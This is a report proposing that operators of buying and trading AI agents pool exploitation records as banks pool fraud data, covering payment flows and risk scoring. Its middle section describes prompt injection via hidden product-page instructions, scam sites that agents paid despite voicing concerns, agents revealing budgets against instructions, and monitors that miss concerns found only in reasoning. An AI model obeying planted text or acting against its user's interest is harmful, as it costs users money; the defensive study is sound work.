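# Fraud data consortia in banking and payments as a model for defending AI agents against exploitation

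## What is a fraud data consortium?

A fraud data consortium is a group of firms that pool records or signals of fraud so that each can act on the others' experience. Most members are banks, card networks and payment companies, but some consortia include other kinds of firms. Cifas, a British non-profit founded in 1988, also takes in telecoms companies and insurers, according to S&P Global's *Banks, Merchants Highlight Collaboration, Data sharing to Fight Fraud* (2025). The premise is that fraudsters repeat themselves, so a record of fraud against one member helps another recognise the next attempt.

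Fraud losses are large enough to justify some effort to pool data. In the UK alone, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses data reported by the trade body's member firms. The easiest way to see why pooling might help is to follow a payment and look at what each party knows.

### A card payment

A typical card payment has five parties: the cardholder, the merchant, the cardholder's bank (the issuer), the merchant's bank (the acquirer) and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network licenses issuers and acquirers, sets the rules and usually carries the messages between the two banks.

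Suppose someone buys a £120 pair of headphones online. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services* (2021) describes what happens next. Software on the merchant's site captures the card details and sends them to the acquirer, which forwards an authorisation request through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks, among other things, that the account holds enough money and that nobody has reported the card lost or stolen. It then approves or declines the payment and sends its answer back by the same route. The merchant generally receives the money one to several days after the sale. If the cardholder later disputes the payment, the issuer can start a chargeback, which reverses the payment and moves the loss to another party.

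Each of these parties knows something different. The merchant knows about the headphones, the delivery address and how the customer behaved on the site, but not what the same card bought elsewhere that morning. The issuer has the cardholder's whole history with that card, but all it gets about the contents of the basket is a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the type of business. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Big Businesses Caught in the Crosshairs* explains that this code shows where a customer used the card, not which items they bought. The acquirer can follow one merchant's card sales and disputes over time, but it knows little about the customers beyond their card numbers.

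The network has the widest view, covering a great many banks, but it sees only a little about each payment. Americans for Tax Reform, a US lobby group, says networks see the card number, the merchant's name and location, the category code, the date and the amount. That list is probably too short for online sales, where identity checks can add details of the customer's device.

Some card systems avoid this divided view. CGAP, a financial-inclusion group housed at the World Bank, points out that in a three-party system such as American Express, one firm serves both the cardholder and the merchant, so it sees the customer's account directly. But Visa and Mastercard, which both keep issuer and acquirer separate, carried about 98% of card payments at UK outlets in 2018, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

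### A push payment

A push payment is a transfer that the payer's bank sends on the payer's instruction. The payer enters a name, an account number and an amount. The payer's bank checks that the instruction comes from its customer and that the money is available, and may also check whether the name matches the account. It then sends the payment through a payment system to the payee's bank, which credits the payee. On a modern system this takes seconds. The payer has no equivalent of a chargeback, and the money is usually hard to recover once the payee has moved it on.

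Here the payer's bank knows a good deal about the payer, including that she has never paid this account before, but it has only a name and an account number for the payee. The payee's bank knows who opened the account and when, and whether money leaves as fast as it arrives, but not what the payer thought she was paying for. Money leaving that quickly is a common sign of a mule account, one that receives or moves on the proceeds of fraud.

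Payment systems, too, have broad but shallow data. In *Project Hertha*, the Bank of England and the BIS Innovation Hub, part of the central-bank-owned Bank for International Settlements, tested ways to detect financial crime. In the experiment, banks hold all the data on their own customers, across every payment method, while the system operator sees only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and pseudonymous identifiers for the payer and payee. Many real systems also hold names and addresses, but the project left these out, partly on privacy grounds. In *Working together to ensure financial integrity* (2025), Cecilia Skingsley, then head of the Hub, described payment systems as having a "bird's eye view" of payers and payees.

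### Authorised and unauthorised fraud

In unauthorised fraud, somebody other than the account holder makes the payment, for instance with stolen card details. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster deceives the account holder into sending the money. Most payment security checks that the right person is giving the instruction, so APP fraud can pass these checks. In the first half of 2026, UK losses to APP fraud rose 22% to £316 million while unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). APP fraud therefore made up nearly half of the total.

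UK Finance further divides APP fraud into malicious redirection and malicious payee fraud, a distinction that is useful for thinking about AI agents. In malicious redirection, the payer means to pay someone legitimate but the money goes elsewhere. For example, a house buyer receives forged bank details and sends the deposit to a criminal instead of the solicitor. In malicious payee fraud, the payer pays the intended person, but that person is a fraudster, such as a seller who never delivers or someone running a bogus investment scheme. Losses to malicious payees rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million, and redirection now accounts for under a quarter of APP losses.

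Checking the payee's name can catch a redirected payment, but it does little against a malicious payee, whose name is quite likely to match. It would be more useful for the payer's bank to know how the payee treated previous payers, but most of them use other banks.

### Why a fraudster looks new to every bank

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster advertises concert tickets that do not exist and collects £400 from each of twenty people, who all use different banks. Each payer's bank sees one modest payment to an unfamiliar account, much like thousands of others that day. The payee's bank sees twenty payments from strangers, as it might for a small business. The fraudster takes £8,000 even though nobody has been careless.

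Now suppose the third victim complains straight away and her bank's record of the complaint reaches the other banks at once. They could then prevent the remaining seventeen payments, worth £6,800, which they could not do without the record. A loss at one bank can therefore give the others information worth money. The victim's bank gains nothing from sharing the record in this instance, since its own customer's £400 has already gone.

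If a fraud ring uses one internet address against several banks, each bank alone would probably miss it, but a shared database could flag the address, as PYMNTS's *How Data-Sharing Consortium Approaches Are Beating Back Bank Fraud* describes. Money launderers deliberately exploit the gaps in what each bank can see by running chains of transactions through accounts at several institutions.

Banks also have few examples of criminal payments to learn from. The BIS Innovation Hub team used expert advice and existing statistics to set the crime rates in its simulated data at 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions. At the 0.04% rate, a bank that handles a million payments has about 400 criminal ones, spread over many schemes. The shortage is worst at small banks. In March 2024 the U.S. Department of the Treasury warned that firms share too little fraud data and that smaller institutions may lack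 the data to train large models of their own.

But the invented case overstates the value of pooling in two ways. Victims rarely complain so fast. UK Finance notes that people can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a fraud, and until they do there is no loss to report. A record also helps only if something in it comes up again, such as an account number, a device or a method. UK Finance puts only one cash value on shared records. Its members exchanged more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, with associated savings of £4.9 million, or roughly £5 a record. That figure covers a single channel of sharing, so it is a poor guide to what pooling as a whole is worth, but it suggests that most individual records are worth very little and that volume matters.

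### What members pool

Members can pool three rather different things: transactions, named suspects, and models or patterns.

Pooling transactions means sending both ordinary and fraudulent payments to a central party, which uses them to compute a risk score, a number estimating how likely a payment, account or deal is to be fraudulent. FICO, an American analytics company, says more than 9,000 financial institutions contribute anonymised data to its *Falcon Intelligence Network* in this way. Without the ordinary payments, a model could not learn what normal looks like and would produce too many false positives, which are legitimate payments, accounts or sellers that it wrongly flags.

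A list of named suspects is simpler, because a member can look up an applicant and act on the result without any modelling. One example is the UK's National Fraud Database, which Cifas runs. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members filed over 220,000 cases with it between January and June 2026. The drawback of such a list is that a wrong entry follows a person from bank to bank.

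Members can share patterns, which describe how a fraud unfolds and need not identify who carried it out. One example is the addition of new payees followed by large transfers. It comes from U.S. Treasury guidance on section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets American financial institutions exchange information about suspected crime. Members can also share what a model has learned. In federated learning, one of the techniques Skingsley recommended, each firm trains a common model on its own customers' data and shares only the resulting adjustments to the model. Sharing patterns or model adjustments reveals the least about customers, and a pattern stays useful after the fraudster changes accounts, but this kind of sharing leaves each member with more work to do.

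Real services mix these. The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* surveys twelve exchanges operating in the US, including two from the company behind Zelle, an American network for transfers between bank accounts. One gives a bank a risk score before it sends a payment. The other tells a member bank when a payment it received has been reported as fraud. The survey found that no single exchange holds all the data needed to follow a scam from beginning to end.

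### The proposal for AI agents

In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that chooses and makes purchases or trades on someone's behalf. Its operator is the firm that runs it, for itself or for its customers. An exploiter is a counterparty that profits from the agent's errors, through fraud or lawful deals. For example, a seller commits fraud by hiding instructions to the agent in a product page to get paid for nothing. But a seller who works out that a certain agent always accepts the third offer, and sets prices accordingly, may not be breaking any law.

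The proposal is for operators to pool records of how people successfully exploited their agents, as banks pool records of fraud. The reasoning is the same as in the ticket seller's story, with operators in place of banks. Someone who finds a trick that works on one operator's agent can try it on another's. The second operator has only its own agents' dealings to go on, so it sees a new counterparty making a plausible offer. This is an inference from how banking works, and none of the banking figures above measures it.

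When an AI agent buys something with its user's permission, the payment is authorised and will pass the bank's identity checks. The closest banking equivalent to someone who exploits the agent is a malicious payee, against whom those checks are weakest. But the agent's operator can record the listing, the offers and the agent's own steps towards the deal, which is far more than an issuer learns about a purchase. Operators might therefore have better data to pool than banks do.

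Defenses for AI agents might copy three features of the banking arrangements. Real-time scoring computes a payment's risk score while the payment is being made, early enough to stop it. Loss-sharing divides a fraud loss among several parties. For example, British banks must compensate eligible victims of APP fraud up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks usually split the cost, according to S&P Global. Membership rules determine who may join and what they must contribute. These rules often require reciprocity, which means a member may use shared data only if it contributes the same kind of data.

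A feature carries over if it works among operators for the same reason that it works among banks. This is a stricter test than whether operators could adopt it. A card network's rules bind its members because the network licenses them, and a bank without a licence cannot issue the network's cards. If an agent could buy just as well without its operator joining anything, operators could copy those rules word for word and the rules still would not bind them. A copied feature might also help operators for a different reason, but then the banking record would not be evidence for it.

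The test is harder to pass for lawful exploitation. Banks train and check their risk scores on labels, which are confirmed records of whether past cases were fraud. The ticket seller's case is easy to label because there were no tickets. But the seller who waits for the third offer has committed no offence to confirm, and one operator may report the behaviour as exploitation while another regards it as ordinary bargaining.

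## How are AI agents that buy or trade exploited?

Exploiters can profit from AI agents in three main ways. They can deceive an agent, for example with a fake shop, or hide instructions in something it reads, such as a product page. Both are usually fraud. Exploiters can also offer an honest deal that the agent should refuse, which is usually lawful.

### Deception

A deceived agent pays because it has accepted something false about the seller or the goods. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They rebuilt 363 scam websites, including fake shops, bogus investments and loans with an upfront fee, from pages that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported. They gave six AI models a web browser and an ordinary request to carry out on each site, such as booking a rental, with no real money at stake. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final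 step, such as paying or typing in a password, regardless of what it told the user afterwards.

The agents fell for 11% to 35% of the scams, depending on the model. They paid in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but gave away credentials, card details or wallet access in only 2% of the scams that asked for those, possibly because developers train models to guard passwords, while shopping agents are meant to make payments.

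In 45% of the runs that ended in deception, the agent named a risk specific to the site and then went ahead anyway. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private owner, which the site said would not count towards the rent, and then sent the money. Agents that went ahead despite voicing a concern mostly cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. When the researchers asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam, the models correctly identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them. The direct question may have prompted a closer look, so this doesn't prove that the agents knew at the time, but it suggests that recognising a scam is often easier for them than refusing to go ahead.

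In tests on three of the models, adding a sentence to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams reduced deception by 24 percentage points. It also reduced completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. An operator can therefore get some of the benefit of a warning without sharing anything, so a fair test of a consortium is how much a warning about a specific seller adds to a general one.

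The rates could be higher or lower in practice. About half of the archived sites showed no sign of the fraud before payment, so the researchers added one to give the agents a fair chance. Real sites of that sort would be harder to spot. But stronger models than these six were available when the study came out, and they would probably do better. Wu and colleagues did not test people on the same sites, so the study doesn't show whether agents are easier to cheat than humans.

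An earlier experiment shows how much the choice of model can matter. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents deal with the agents of restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants certain items and amenities at the lowest price. In one set of runs, some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or false scares about competitors in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of these. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more of their payments to businesses that used fake awards or reviews. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but operators may still choose small ones to save money.

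### Hidden instructions

In prompt injection, an exploiter plants text in something the agent reads, and the model treats the text as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its user's request and a seller's product description as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. A human shopper who reads "always buy this brand" on a label knows she doesn't have to obey it, but a model may treat the same words as an instruction from its user.

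Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tried this on a shopping agent they built on Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The protocol relies on mandates, which are checkable records of what the user allowed the agent to do. Separate mandates record what the user wants, the contents of the cart and the permission to pay. The user signs each one cryptographically, so nobody can alter the order after approval.

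The team ran the agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and always asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. With ordinary listings, the agent ranked sensible products first in ten trials, apart from a minor glitch in one. When the team hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking plainly contradicted the user's request. The mandates stayed valid throughout. In a separate test, the team posed as a malicious user and typed instructions to reveal other customers' data, which worked in two of ten trials.

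A valid mandate shows that the user approved a purchase, but not that the agent chose it for the user's reasons. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), lists misuse under valid authorisation as an unsolved problem. Authorised push payment (APP) fraud gets past a bank's checks in the same way, because the customer approves the payment.

Ten successes in ten trials don't rule out a true success rate of around 70%, and all the trials used one request and one model. The team measured rankings, not completed purchases. In the version they tested, the user reviews the cart before signing, so some users would notice the wrong brand. An agent with permission to buy without that review would not have this check.

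Results also depend on the set-up, so an operator can't safely infer from one such test how its own agent would fare. In the Magentic Marketplace runs, the same Gemini model mostly resisted injection, though the strongest version had some effect on it in the restaurant market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again almost unaffected, but injection often redirected every payment that GPT-4o and the two small open models made.

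### Lawful deals

In a lawful but exploitative deal, the agent agrees to terms it can read and its user ends up worse off, even though the seller tells no lies and plants no instructions. The standard example in decision theory is the money pump, which exploits circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Circular preferences can come from a rule that looks sensible. Suppose an agent compares headphones on sound, battery life and weight, and prefers whichever pair is better on at least two of the three. The shop sells three pairs:

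| | Sound | Battery life | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

The agent prefers A to B because A has better sound and battery life. It prefers C to A because C has better battery life and weighs less. It prefers B to C because B has better sound and weighs less. If the agent owns B, a seller can offer to swap B for A for a $1 fee, then charge another $1 to swap A for C, and another $1 to swap C for B. The agent accepts each time because it prefers what it gets to what it gives up. It ends up with B again but is $3 poorer, and the seller can repeat the same trades.

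A standard objection, that no sensible agent would keep paying, holds if the agent looks ahead or keeps a record. For example, an agent that refuses to pay for anything it has already traded away would turn down the last swap and lose only $2. But this defence works only if the agent's memory covers all the swaps, and a seller could spread them over several sessions or accounts. The pump also works only if the agent values each improvement at $1 or more.

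Losses are less clear-cut when agents bargain. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price or an estimate of it. The buyer's agent had a budget ranging from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the list price.

In the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, weaker buying agents paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did against the same strong seller. Weaker selling agents took in 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did against a strong buyer. On these figures, the operators of selling agents have more to lose, so a consortium might want them as members, even though discussion of shopping agents tends to focus on buyers.

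Some agents also paid more than the list price. This typically happened when the seller asked about the budget early, the buyer revealed it despite instructions not to, and the seller then set a price to match. The stronger models tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, never overpaid in this way. But larger budgets also made agents in general bargain less hard. Average discounts varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets.

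None of these sellers had studied a particular agent in order to find its weak points. Several known habits would reward one that did:

- **Opening offers.** Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents could work out what the other side valued but made poor use of it, and that the opening offers largely determined the final deal. A seller could gain simply by starting high.
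- **Speed.** Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested favoured the first offer to arrive, and chose it 60% to 100% of the time. Taking the first of three equally good offers costs nothing, but a seller who knows about the habit can answer fastest and charge more.
- **Persistence.** Earlier research summarised in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) found that people can easily exploit models by persisting or by writing manipulative prompts, and that models tend to concede where a person would hold out.

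Better models may not prevent exploitation. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that exploitable biases in bargaining remain common in frontier models despite other advances. Bargaining strength is also relative, so a user gains little from a better agent if the other side also upgrades. In Anthropic's Project Deal, which *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes, employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less.

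*From Chats to Markets* (2026), which introduces a test market called AgenticPay, reports, however, that current models showed a basic resistance to obvious tricks in contracts. It also calls for tests against attackers who adapt, and those attackers matter most here. The evidence suggests that lawful exploitation of agents is possible and that the measured losses per deal are often small, but it is still unclear how much a determined exploiter could take.

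### Incidents

Businesses already let agents negotiate. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. There are far fewer reports of outsiders exploiting such agents than the experiments might suggest.

In the clearest case so far, ChatGPT recommended fake shops that took payment and delivered nothing. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next absorbed it. That left shoppers searching for a brand with no official website, as Anna Jones of the scam-checking service Ask Silver explained in Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*. Criminals put up copies of the shop. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reports that by June, ChatGPT was listing links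 to fake versions of Russell & Bromley and of the homeware retailer Dunelm, with discounts of up to 80%.

National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* reports that AI recommendations send hundreds of visitors a day to scam websites. The British consumer-protection body blames criminals who plant documents in the data that developers use to train models. A simpler explanation is that chatbots may find convincing copies of shops when they search the live web, which would require no tampering with their training. The remedy depends on the cause, because an operator can drop a site from search results at once but cannot quickly retrain a model. Talk Android's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results* reports that some of the fake shops disappeared from ChatGPT's results after OpenAI heard about them.

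The buyers in this case were people, who typed in their own card details. The case shows that an AI system can pick fake shops when it chooses sellers. A shopping agent also has to choose sellers, but the case doesn't show an agent paying a fake shop.

In *Agentic Commerce* (2025), Visa warns of counterfeit merchants "engineered specifically to exploit" AI agents, with very low prices and sites that pass automated security checks. Once an agent has paid, the merchant can reuse the card data. Visa describes this as a possibility, without naming a case or giving a count.

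Visa's published figures do not show how often AI agents are exploited. Visa found that posts mentioning "AI Agent" in underground forums rose by more than 450% in six months, but its *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes criminals in such forums discussing agents as tools for fraud, not as targets. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) counts nearly $1 billion in attempted scams in the second half of 2025 but gives no separate figure for scams on agents. In November 2026, Visa (2026) concluded from activity in the first half of the year that AI was speeding up existing kinds of fraud, not creating entirely new ones. That conclusion is more credible because Visa sells fraud protection and so has some reason to exaggerate new threats.

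Experiments show that AI agents can be exploited, but how often criminals exploit them is unknown. Few incidents are known, which may be because few agents yet spend money without a person watching, or because nobody is recording the losses.

### How this differs from fraud on people

Copies of an AI agent are much more alike than people are, so a trick that fools one copy will probably fool many. An operator may serve a million users with the same agent, and several operators may build on the same model. This raises the possible losses, but it also makes a warning from one operator more useful to the others.

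Models share some weaknesses but not others. Bansal and colleagues tested models from several developers and found the preference for the first offer in all of them. But Wu and colleagues found 105 tasks on which different models identified the same main concern and then made opposite decisions. A report of a successful trick would therefore be more useful if it recorded which model the agent was using.

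The similarity between agents also helps defenders, because an operator that learns of a trick can change the instructions of all its agents overnight. When a bank warns its customers about a scam, it can't make them read the warning.

An exploiter can probe an agent with little effort, showing it thousands of slightly different listings or offers and recording which ones work. A fraudster who tries out a story on people has to spend time on each of them, and any of them may go to the police. Card criminals already do something similar to probing agents. Visa's *Five Forces* describes how they test card numbers at merchants around the world, at a rate too low to trigger any single merchant's limits. Only somebody with data from many merchants would find the pattern.

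Some probing would be invisible even to a consortium. Wu and colleagues ran commercial models against scam sites on their own computers, and an exploiter could rent the same models and develop a trick in the same way before trying it on any operator's agent. This practice is less useful against an operator that has added its own instructions and checks, because the rented model would behave differently from the operator's agent.

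People who lose money to a fake shop are usually warier next time, but an agent that keeps no record of past tasks faces the same trick as if for the first time. The Magentic Marketplace experiments used agents of this kind, since they didn't require the agents or the market to learn from past deals. Operators can give their agents a memory, and a consortium's records could add other operators' experience to it. The software would have to check those records before each deal, because an agent won't pick up warnings from the news as a person might.

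Finally, many losses would go unnoticed. The buyers of the non-existent concert tickets eventually found out, but a user whose agent pays $510 for a phone it could have bought for $500 still receives the phone and has no reason to complain. That 2% overpayment is about what the weaker buyers lost in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Without a complaint, no one labels the purchase as a loss, so there is nothing to share. Who looks for such losses will also depend on who bears them.

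An operator could search its own records instead, but the search would have to include the agents' reasoning. Wu and colleagues examined 220 deceived runs in which the agent had raised a concern specific to the site. In 164 of them, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, so a monitor that read just the responses would have missed it. Reasoning doesn't help when the agent suspects nothing. To find ordinary overpayments, an operator would need to compare what its agents paid with what other sellers were charging.

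### What a trick costs and earns

A made-up example shows how fast a warning has to be. An exploiter sends an agent 2,000 trial offers at 5 cents each, so finding a trick costs the exploiter $100. The trick earns $20 each time it is used. Ten operators run agents with the same weakness, and each notices after 50 losses.

If the operators share nothing, the exploiter collects $20 from each of 500 deals, or $10,000, for a profit of $9,900 after its $100 outlay. If it instead attacks the operators one after another, and the first to notice warns all the others at once, it stops at 50 deals and $1,000. Pooling has saved the operators $9,000, but the exploiter still makes $900 and has good reason to look for another trick. It breaks even at the fifth deal, so it loses money only if the warning comes before then.

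Banks rarely detect a new fraud within its first four cases, and operators would probably find this even harder when nobody complains about the losses. So a consortium might greatly reduce its members' losses, but exploitation could still be profitable.

The saving also depends on the order of attack. Suppose the exploiter takes one deal from each operator in turn. By the time the first operator suffers its 50th loss, the other nine have had 49 each. Those 491 losses total $9,820, so the warning saves only $180. A consortium that shares only confirmed cases would therefore be easy to get around. To do better, the operators would have to pool suspicious deals before any one of them was sure. If 50 suspicious deals across the whole group were enough to reveal the trick, the exploiter would again be held to $1,000, with just five losses at each operator.

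Not every operator's agent will have the same weakness. If only three of the ten have it, the exploiter could take $3,000 without sharing between operators and $1,000 with it, even when it attacks the agents one after another. Sharing then saves $2,000 instead of $9,000.

Operators could also make tricks more expensive to find, for example by limiting how many offers a new counterparty can make, or by varying how their agents respond so that a pattern takes longer to find. At 50 cents a probe, the search would cost $1,000, and a warning after 50 losses would wipe out the profit. Limits on offers would do little against an exploiter who practises on a rented copy of the model, but variation might still help if the exploiter can't reproduce it.

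## How is a payment scored while it is being made, and could an agent's deal be?

A fraud warning is most useful before the money moves. Card networks compute a risk score for each payment in the moment between the merchant's request and the issuer's answer. An AI agent's deal has a similar moment, between choosing an offer and accepting it.

### Scoring a card payment

The authorisation request for the £120 headphones contains little information about the sale, so the network's software looks up data the network already holds. It turns this data into features, which are numbers that help a model tell fraud from normal spending.

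Some features come from the card's own history. The software might compare £120 with the cardholder's usual spending, or check how long ago she last used the card. Visa (2024) says its system, Visa Advanced Authorization, uses two years of account history. Other features come from cards issued by different banks. If several of those cards suffered fraud at the same shop this morning, the next payment there is riskier, even on a card that has never had a problem.

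Mastercard's Safety Net monitors the whole network for signs of attack (Levitt, 2025, *When combatting cybercrime, humans need AI — and AI needs humans*). Thousands of new accounts appearing on one website may mean that criminals are guessing card numbers or that the shop is having a sale, so Mastercard's staff sometimes step in to prevent false alarms.

The issuer already has the card's history and could compute those features alone. It needs the network for information about activity on other banks' cards, so that part of the score depends on pooling.

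A model then combines the features. Real models use hundreds, but a made-up example with two shows the idea. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 999. Payments to this shop are 20 times as common among frauds as among legitimate payments, which raises the odds to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. Unusually large amounts are 5 times as common among frauds, which raises the odds to 100 to 999, or about 9%. Multiplying assumes that the two features are separate evidence. If frauds at this shop are always large, multiplying counts the same evidence twice. A trained model can learn such overlaps from past cases.

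In 2019 Visa reported that its system examined more than 500 attributes of each payment in about a millisecond. Its current product description gives a figure of up to 400.

The network sends the score to the issuer, which approves the payment, declines it or follows up with the cardholder. Issuers can write their own rules around the score, and two banks may reasonably treat the same score differently. If the issuer would bear the loss from a fraud, approving the £120 payment at a 9% risk costs it about £11 on average. It should therefore decline if it puts the cost of annoying a good customer at £5, but approve if it puts that cost at £15. The cost of annoyance is real, since a survey that Visa cites found that 51% of cardholders hit by a false decline completed the purchase with another card.

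The fraud label comes later, when the cardholder disputes a charge she did not make. If the bank blocks a payment she did make, she will often call or try again, and the case enters the training data as legitimate. Siegel (2024), a machine-learning consultant, describes both routes in an account of Falcon, FICO's fraud-scoring product. Falcon has nearly a million labelled frauds to learn from. A missed fraud costs a bank money but rarely hurts anyone physically, so banks can tolerate mistakes and learn from them.

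These labels have two weaknesses. FICO counts a complaint as fraud only if the cardholder formally certifies it, and people are less likely to do that for small sums, so the model learns less about small frauds. And when Falcon blocks a payment and nobody objects, the payment counts as fraud, so the model is trained partly on its own decisions. Both weaknesses would probably be worse for agents. Many of their losses would be small, and a user who never saw an offer can't object when the software blocks it.

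### Visa, Mastercard and FICO

Visa started its system in 1993 as CRIS and renamed it Visa Advanced Authorization in 2004, according to American Banker's *How Visa built out its fraud-fighting tech with machine learning*. Visa feeds missed frauds and false declines back into the model.

Mastercard's Decision Intelligence Pro takes up to 50 milliseconds to score a payment, using relationships between the parties around it (Mastercard, 2024). Mastercard is also developing a model that learns its own features. The company's data scientists currently design many features by hand, such as a measure of sudden spikes in spending. In *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026), a Mastercard engineer reports that the new model is better at recognising rare but legitimate purchases, such as a wedding ring, which tend to set off false alarms today.

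Falcon works differently, because FICO doesn't carry payments. In 1992 a small group of banks began pooling their records through a company called HNC Software, which FICO later bought. FICO trains a model on all the members' records, and each bank uses it on its own payments. A bank can't use Falcon without contributing its records. FICO now counts more than 10,000 institutions and over 4 billion cards.

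Falcon is probably the better template for operators. Visa can score every payment on its network because each one has to pass through Visa's systems. Agents' deals don't pass through a central point like this, so an operator would have to send its records somewhere to be scored or run a shared model itself.

Visa says it prevented $30 billion of fraud in the year to June 2024, up from $25 billion in the year to April 2019. Mastercard says modelling showed that its newer system raised fraud detection by 20% on average. These are the companies' own figures for products they sell. Prevented losses are also hard to count, because nobody can be sure what would have happened to a declined payment. If a criminal tries the same stolen card five times, adding up all five attempts could overstate the saving.

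### Finding a breached merchant

Disputes can also reveal where criminals stole the card details. Suppose criminals copy cards at a petrol station in March and spend on them at hundreds of online shops in April. Most of the victims will have used their cards at that petrol station, which is called a common point of purchase. A bank that finds it can replace the other cards used there before criminals spend on them.

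Finding it is harder than it sounds. Counting victims points to the biggest supermarkets, because almost everyone shops there. Dividing victims by customers points to tiny shops, a few of which will have had several unlucky customers by chance. Araujo, Almeida and colleagues (2020), in *BreachRadar*, propose a method that deals with both problems. At first, each victim's card spreads one unit of blame equally over all the places where its owner used it. The method then estimates the probability that criminals breached each place:

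probability = (blame + 0.2) / (cards used there + 15.2)

Next it shifts each card's blame towards the places with higher probabilities, recalculates, and repeats until the numbers settle. Blame therefore collects at the places that best explain the most victims. The added constants reduce the influence of small samples. A kiosk with all the blame for 5 victims among 10 cards gets 21%, while a shop with all the blame for 200 victims among 600 cards gets 33%, despite its lower share of victims.

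The researchers tested the method by planting artificial breaches in real payment data. When 10% of the cards used at a breached place had suffered fraud, the method found over 90% of the breaches, and over 90% of the places it flagged had been breached. When the researchers doubled the number of victims by marking random cards as defrauded, the method could still find about 75% of the breaches, but only half of the places it flagged had been breached. On real data without planted breaches, they calculated that replacing suspect cards would have saved over $2 million in six weeks, even at $10 per new card. About 17% of the replaced cards would otherwise have suffered fraud. Four of the five researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, but the test with planted breaches is fairly convincing.

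Holmes notes in *How to uncover common point of purchase* that the search can start only after some fraud has happened. Pooling data helps because a small bank may have only two of a breach's 200 victims. Members can also benefit without learning which merchant was breached. Krebs on Security (2015) reported that card networks sent each affected bank a list of compromised cards but rarely named the merchant.

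Operators could look for a common point among agents that lost money, such as a web page, product feed or software tool they had all used. Araujo and colleagues suggest using their method in a similar way, to find the malicious file that infected computers have in common. Searching for a common point would matter most for agents with a memory, since a planted instruction could take effect long after the agent read it. If an agent forgets each task, the cause is probably something it read during the same purchase, so the operator has much less to search.

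### Why most alarms are false

Fraud is so rare that even a good scoring system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. If its system catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments, it flags 8,000 frauds and about 50,000 legitimate payments.

| | Payments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 8,000 |
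| Legitimate | 9,990,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 57,950 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,950 alarms are right, or about 14%. In general, if *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *c* the share of frauds caught and *f* the share of legitimate payments flagged, then

share of alarms that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every fraud would raise the share to 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 24%. The ordinary payments that members pool may therefore matter as much as the frauds.

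The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common fraud is. Araujo and colleagues give an industry range of 0.01% to 0.1% of transactions. In the example, fewer than 2% of alarms would be right if 0.01% of transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 62% if 1% were.

Test results can mislead for the same reason. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tested several models on synthetic card payments, 0.58% of which were fraudulent. The best model caught 95% of the frauds, and 67% of its alarms were right. With the same error rates and a fraud rate of 0.1%, about 26% of its alarms would be right.

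Nobody knows the corresponding rate for agents' deals. If exploiters focus on agents, it could be well above 0.1%, in which case alarms would be right more often than in banking.

A low share of correct alarms is also less of a problem if responding to an alarm takes little effort. The bank in the example flags one payment in 173. At that rate, an agent that made ten purchases a month and asked its user about each flagged one would ask a question roughly every 17 months, which most people could tolerate. A trading agent that makes 1,000 deals a day would send its user roughly six questions a day, most of them needless, and the user might soon approve them without looking.

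### What an agent's deal would offer

The table shows four groups of features an operator could take from its record of a deal, and whether other operators' data would improve each group.

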